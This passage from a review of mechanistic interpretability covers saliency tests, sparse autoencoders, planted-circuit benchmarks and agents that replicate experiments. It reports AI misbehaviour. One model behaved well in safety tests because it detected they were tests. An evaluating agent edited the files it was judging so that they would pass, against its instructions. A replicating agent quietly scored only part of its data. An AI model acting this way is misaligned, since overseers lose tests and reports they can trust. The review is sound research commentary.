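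The essay's list is a selective history. Some saliency methods failed the randomization tests (in 2018, not 2020 as the essay says), but the plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed. The list also omits findings that held or became stronger, such as the board state in the Othello model. The approach the essay favours has had similar trouble. Contrast-consistent search also looks for a pattern across many neurons, and the word "banana" misled it. The essay's argument from complexity is stronger against a complete account of a model than against an account of one behaviour. Its evidence on practical usefulness is harder to rebut, because SAEs lost to simpler methods on several tasks that people care about.

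Other critics blame a failure to learn from older work. They say researchers adopted the name "mechanistic interpretability" partly to set themselves apart from explanation methods with known weaknesses, and then ran into the same weaknesses. Two cases give this view some support. Alain and Bengio showed in 2016 that probes can do well on an untrained network, yet six years later the original tests of contrast-consistent search still did not include random probes. Wiegreffe and Pinter found in 2019 that attention weights can change when researchers retrain a network from a different starting point, and researchers reported much the same about SAE latents in 2025.

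Researchers also seem to have learned from earlier mistakes. Bricken and colleagues included a randomization test in their 2023 study of SAEs. In the larger audit by Lin and Liu, all six papers on SAEs used a score in place of a causal argument, but only two of the seven on activation patching did. Lin and Liu suggest that earlier papers on misleading patching results had made researchers in that area more careful. The samples are very small, and the raters had not read the full papers.

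Lan and colleagues are more forgiving. They think it is good for a new field to be flexible while nobody yet knows what a sound experiment looks like, though they believe interpretability now has enough experience to set standards. Joshi and colleagues similarly attribute the overclaims to a young field's lack of shared terms, not to unreliable findings. This defence is reasonable for the early years, but gradient saliency maps for deep networks are almost 13 years old, and the defence is less convincing for mistakes the field had already identified.

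The lags don't show whether interpretability research is worth the investment, because how quickly a field corrects its mistakes doesn't determine how much useful work it produces. Hendrycks and Hiscott ask about returns, which depend on what interpretability methods can do that cheaper methods can't. Critics also say the field repeats its mistakes. Testing that claim would require measuring how often new work runs the old tests before publication, which neither audit did.

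## Attempts to bring the checks forward

In most of the direct tests described so far, someone doubted a claim and then had to devise an experiment. Since 2023, researchers have tried to prepare checks in advance. They have built networks whose workings they already know, set up shared benchmarks, tied their own projects to scored tasks, and had AI agents repeat experiments.

### Networks with a planted mechanism

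The people who tested the claims about Othello and modular addition could check them against known right answers. *Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that builds transformers for which such answers are also known. A researcher writes a short program, such as one that reports what share of the tokens so far are the letter x, and the compiler turns it into the weights of a transformer that runs it. Because the weights come from the program and not from training, the researcher knows what each part does. She can then run a circuit-finding method on the transformer and count how many of the true parts the method finds.

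*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) points out, though, that compiled networks are unusual: most of their weights and activations are zero, and none of their features are in superposition. A method that does well on them may do badly on a trained network. *Tracr* lists lack of realism among the compiler's limits and describes it as unlikely that anyone will ever compile a full language model.

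Gupta and colleagues train a network to imitate a program step by step, assigning each step to a component such as an attention head. They run the program and the network on an input $b$, but give one step the value it would have for another input, $s$. Training pushes the network to produce the same altered answer as the program. This kind of training, which Geiger and colleagues introduced earlier, never intervenes on components with no assigned step.

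Suppose the program computes $3x + 2$, and the network adds up three components, of which only one has a step assigned to it. If that component computes $3x + 2$ and the other two compute $x$ and $-x$, the network is always right. It also passes every swap of the assigned component. But with $b = 1$ and $s = 4$, swapping only the component that computes $x$ changes the answer from 5 to 8, so a part that is supposedly outside the mechanism affects the output. Gupta and colleagues therefore add a penalty:

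$$L_{\text{strict}} = \sum_{b,s} \ell\big(y_b,\; N(b;\, U \leftarrow s)\big)$$

Here $N(b;\, U \leftarrow s)$ is the network's output for $b$ when an unassigned component $U$ takes its value from $s$, $y_b$ is the right answer for $b$, and $\ell$ measures the difference between them.

InterpBench contains 86 networks trained in this way, 85 that follow small programs and one that follows a simplified version of the circuit for the John and Mary task. Gupta and colleagues used 16 of them to compare five circuit-finding methods. One method, ACDC, intervenes on the connections between components to find which ones matter. Another, subnetwork probing, uses gradients to learn which parts it can switch off. An earlier comparison, based largely on circuits that people had worked out by hand, had found little difference between the two. ACDC was clearly better on the planted circuits, where a randomly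 chosen ACDC score beat a randomly chosen subnetwork probing score about 74% of the time. A faster method that estimates the effect of each connection from a single gradient did poorly, but a version with integrated gradients did about as well as ACDC.

This ranking may partly reflect how the networks were made. Gupta and colleagues found that gradients in their networks were very small, possibly because they had trained the networks until they made no errors. This could explain why some gradient-based methods did badly. They also found that setting a component to zero, instead of swapping its value, could change the output even if the component lay outside the planted circuit. Zeroing is widely considered unreliable, but the result may also mean that the "known" circuits are not entirely correct.

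InterpBench acknowledges that results on such small networks, each with a single task, may not carry over to larger models. It still holds that a method that fails on the benchmark will not be faithful on a state-of-the-art language model. That seems a sensible rule of thumb, but the small gradients show how a sound method could fail for a reason peculiar to these networks. Success is even weaker evidence, because the TopK sparse autoencoders (SAEs) that recovered planted features so well showed no clear advantage over partly random SAEs on real activations.

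### A shared benchmark

Circuit scores depend on minor choices of method, so good scores from two papers may not be comparable. *MIB* (2025), the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, is a shared benchmark that fixes the models, tasks and scoring in advance, so that methods for locating mechanisms can be compared directly. Its results support attribution methods, but count against SAEs as a way to isolate known causal variables, which are quantities an algorithm has to track, such as which name appears twice in the sentence about John and Mary.

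The benchmark came out in April 2025, after the studies of steering, probing and harmful requests had reported disappointing results for SAEs, so it did more to confirm the revised view of SAEs than to bring it about sooner. It should help more with later methods, because researchers can compare a new method with existing ones before publishing it. Its developers call it a "living benchmark" and plan to extend it as new methods appear.

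Researchers have no known correct interpretation of a trained model to compare against, so they need to check the scores they use to judge interpretations. The audit of SAEBench found tests on which SAEs scored lower as they trained. A fault like that in a shared benchmark would mislead everyone who used it.

### Tasks with a score

In a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda explains why his team at Google DeepMind stopped aiming for a near-complete account of how models work. In the first half of 2024, the team tried to improve the reconstruction scores of SAEs, and he does not think he learned much from that work. He learned more once the team asked what SAEs could be used for and compared them with simpler methods.

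The team now starts from a distant goal, such as preventing future models from detecting that they are being tested. It then looks for a proxy task, an objective task on today's models that should track progress towards that goal. Nanda's main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misaligned behaviour in safety tests because it had detected that they were tests. Researchers took the difference between the model's activations for prompts like "you're in a test" and "you are talking to a real user", and subtracted it while the model ran. This seemed to stop the model from detecting the tests, so the researchers could use them again.

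This example supports trying simple methods first, since the researchers used little more than a subtraction. But even a clear score can have more than one explanation. If a model misbehaves more often after the subtraction, it may have stopped recognizing the test, or the subtraction may have also removed something that restrained its behaviour.

*Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (2026) proposes a proxy task for evaluating explanations. A language model tries to repair a malfunctioning agent using an explanation, which is scored by how much it helps. The baseline is a repair attempt without an explanation, so an explanation gets no credit for a bug the language model would have fixed anyway. According to the paper, this measures only one use of explanations. Others include helping people decide how far to trust a system.

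Critics of the pragmatic approach object that a method can improve a metric without helping anyone understand the model. Steering can make bad behaviour rarer without revealing its cause, and a correct account of a mechanism may not improve any score. If researchers keep only methods that beat simple baselines, they may abandon work that explains a mechanism but improves no score. Work on the Clock and Pizza networks, for example, would have been at risk, because scoring the networks' answers could not distinguish them.

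A proxy task can test understanding, however. Zhong and colleagues distinguished the two kinds of network using a prediction about their gradients, and the teams that investigated a model with a hidden aim succeeded only if they identified the aim. The objection therefore applies more to badly chosen tasks than to tasks in general.

A harder objection to answer is that people doing fundamental research often cannot say in advance what it will be good for. The superposition hypothesis, for example, eventually led to SAEs and their use in studying text, but a team that needed to see a use quickly might have dropped it.

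Nanda agrees that curiosity can be a powerful guide. His team lets people explore freely, but aims to check after two weeks whether they can find an objective task that shows their discovery is true and useful. If they can't, they try another approach or problem. Choosing the task after exploring partly answers the objection, but two weeks is very short for work whose use nobody can foresee.

Proxy tasks would probably have led researchers to compare SAEs with simpler methods on practical work earlier, since linear probes and labelled data had been available for years. Proxy tasks are less useful for checking claims about faithfulness, because an unfaithful explanation can still be useful.

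### Agents that repeat the experiments

In *The Story is Not the Science*, published in February 2026, people took an average of 2.2 hours to check a project by hand. An AI agent built on Claude Code usually took less than 30 minutes for projects by other AI agents and about an hour for those by people. Of the 30 projects, 20 were by AI agents, with ten replicating known findings and ten studying open questions. The other ten were code repositories by human researchers, including the one for causal tracing and ROME.

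The evaluating agent runs the code and checks whether the conclusions match the recorded results. It then repeats the experiment in a fresh session without access to the original report and compares the two sets of results. It also tests the finding on a different model or new data.

More than 90% of the projects failed at least one check of reproducibility. On average, projects failed checks of whether the code ran properly 60% of the time, and checks of whether the plan, code, results and conclusions were consistent 27.3% of the time. A project could fail a check even if its findings were right, because a failure in any of three evaluation runs counted and one of the code checks penalized mere repetition. Human evaluators agreed with the evaluating agent on that check for only 30% to 40% of projects. AI agents produced two-thirds of the projects, so the averages are weak evidence about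 published research.

An AI agent replicated a published study of how GPT-2 completes acronyms and reported a correlation of 0.66 for its circuit. The agent evaluating the replication got 0.72, a difference of more than 8% where the rules allowed 5%, and the mismatch appeared in all three runs. The first agent had scored only the first 20 examples without mentioning it. The error was in the replication, not the original paper, and correcting it improved the score. The human evaluator had found nothing wrong with this project. In another replication, an AI agent claimed strong support for a circuit that retained −4.2% of the model's performance.

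Across all 30 projects, the evaluating agent found 67 of the 87 problems that people had identified and 51 that they had missed. Three of the paper's authors did the human review, with only one reviewing each project. The agent also needed supervision, because in early runs it sometimes edited the files it was judging to justify a pass, although its instructions forbade this.

Agents can also repeat a finding from memory. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave an agent six published circuits and asked it to work out what each component did. Its answers often matched the published ones. But Claude Opus 4.1, the model behind the agent, could list the heads in the John and Mary circuit and their functions without running any experiments. The agent also used its experimental results, since it did much worse on this circuit when the researchers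 almost completely scrambled them.

The published answers were not always right either. An earlier study of Pythia-160M had labelled one head a "previous-token" head, one that attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this, so Haklay and colleagues checked 150 texts and found that the previous token got the most attention in only 42% of cases. Scoring the agent against the published label would have counted its doubt as an error. Haklay and colleagues also propose a test that needs no published answers. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's output. By this test, the experts' groupings of heads were better than random ones in all five circuits examined.

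In *Mechanist*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (August 2026) gave agents a harder task, which was to design their own experiments to test claims from 16 recent interpretability papers. Each system saw only the claim, not the paper or its code. Three human experts and two language models judged how well each system used data, designed its experiment, ran it and analysed the results. The human experts gave the Mechanist system between 83.3% and 92.2% on these four measures, about 9% to 13% ahead of Claude Code. The language models also ranked Mechanist first, but by a smaller margin.

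The developers scored their own system, and the scores measure the quality of the experiments rather than the truth of the 16 claims. A system could get credit for contradicting a paper if it plausibly explained the difference. Although the papers were withheld, the underlying model may have read them in training and remembered them.

### What re-running the code would have found

Repeating the original experiments would have done little to expose the problems in the five main cases.

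| Claim | Likely result of re-running the original code | What exposed a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation explains image labels | The same maps | Replacing the trained weights with random ones |
| Attention weights explain outputs | The same heat maps | Changing the attention weights and watching the output |
| Causal tracing shows where to edit | The same traces and successful edits | Comparing traces and edits fact by fact across layers |
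| Contrast-consistent search finds knowledge | Similar accuracy | Random probes, then planted words and opinions |
| SAE latents are the model's features | Readable latents | Looking for words that a latent should respond to but misses |

Retraining from a different random seed would have revealed more, since attention weights and SAE latents can change between runs. But even where existing code helped the critics, as with contrast-consistent search, someone still had to think of the new test.

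*The Story is Not the Science* tests whether a finding generalizes by checking that it holds for at least one new example, and the agent has up to three attempts to find a suitable model or data. Causal tracing would probably have passed this test, since larger models showed a similar pattern. Its critics, by contrast, looked for cases where the claim should have held but did not.

Agents that design their own experiments, as Mechanist does, could in principle run tests like those in the last column. They would need instructions to try to disprove a claim as well as to reproduce it. Several of the necessary controls, such as random weights, random probes and simple baselines, are well known and easy to run. The checklist in *The Story is Not the Science* includes error bars and working code but not a randomization test.
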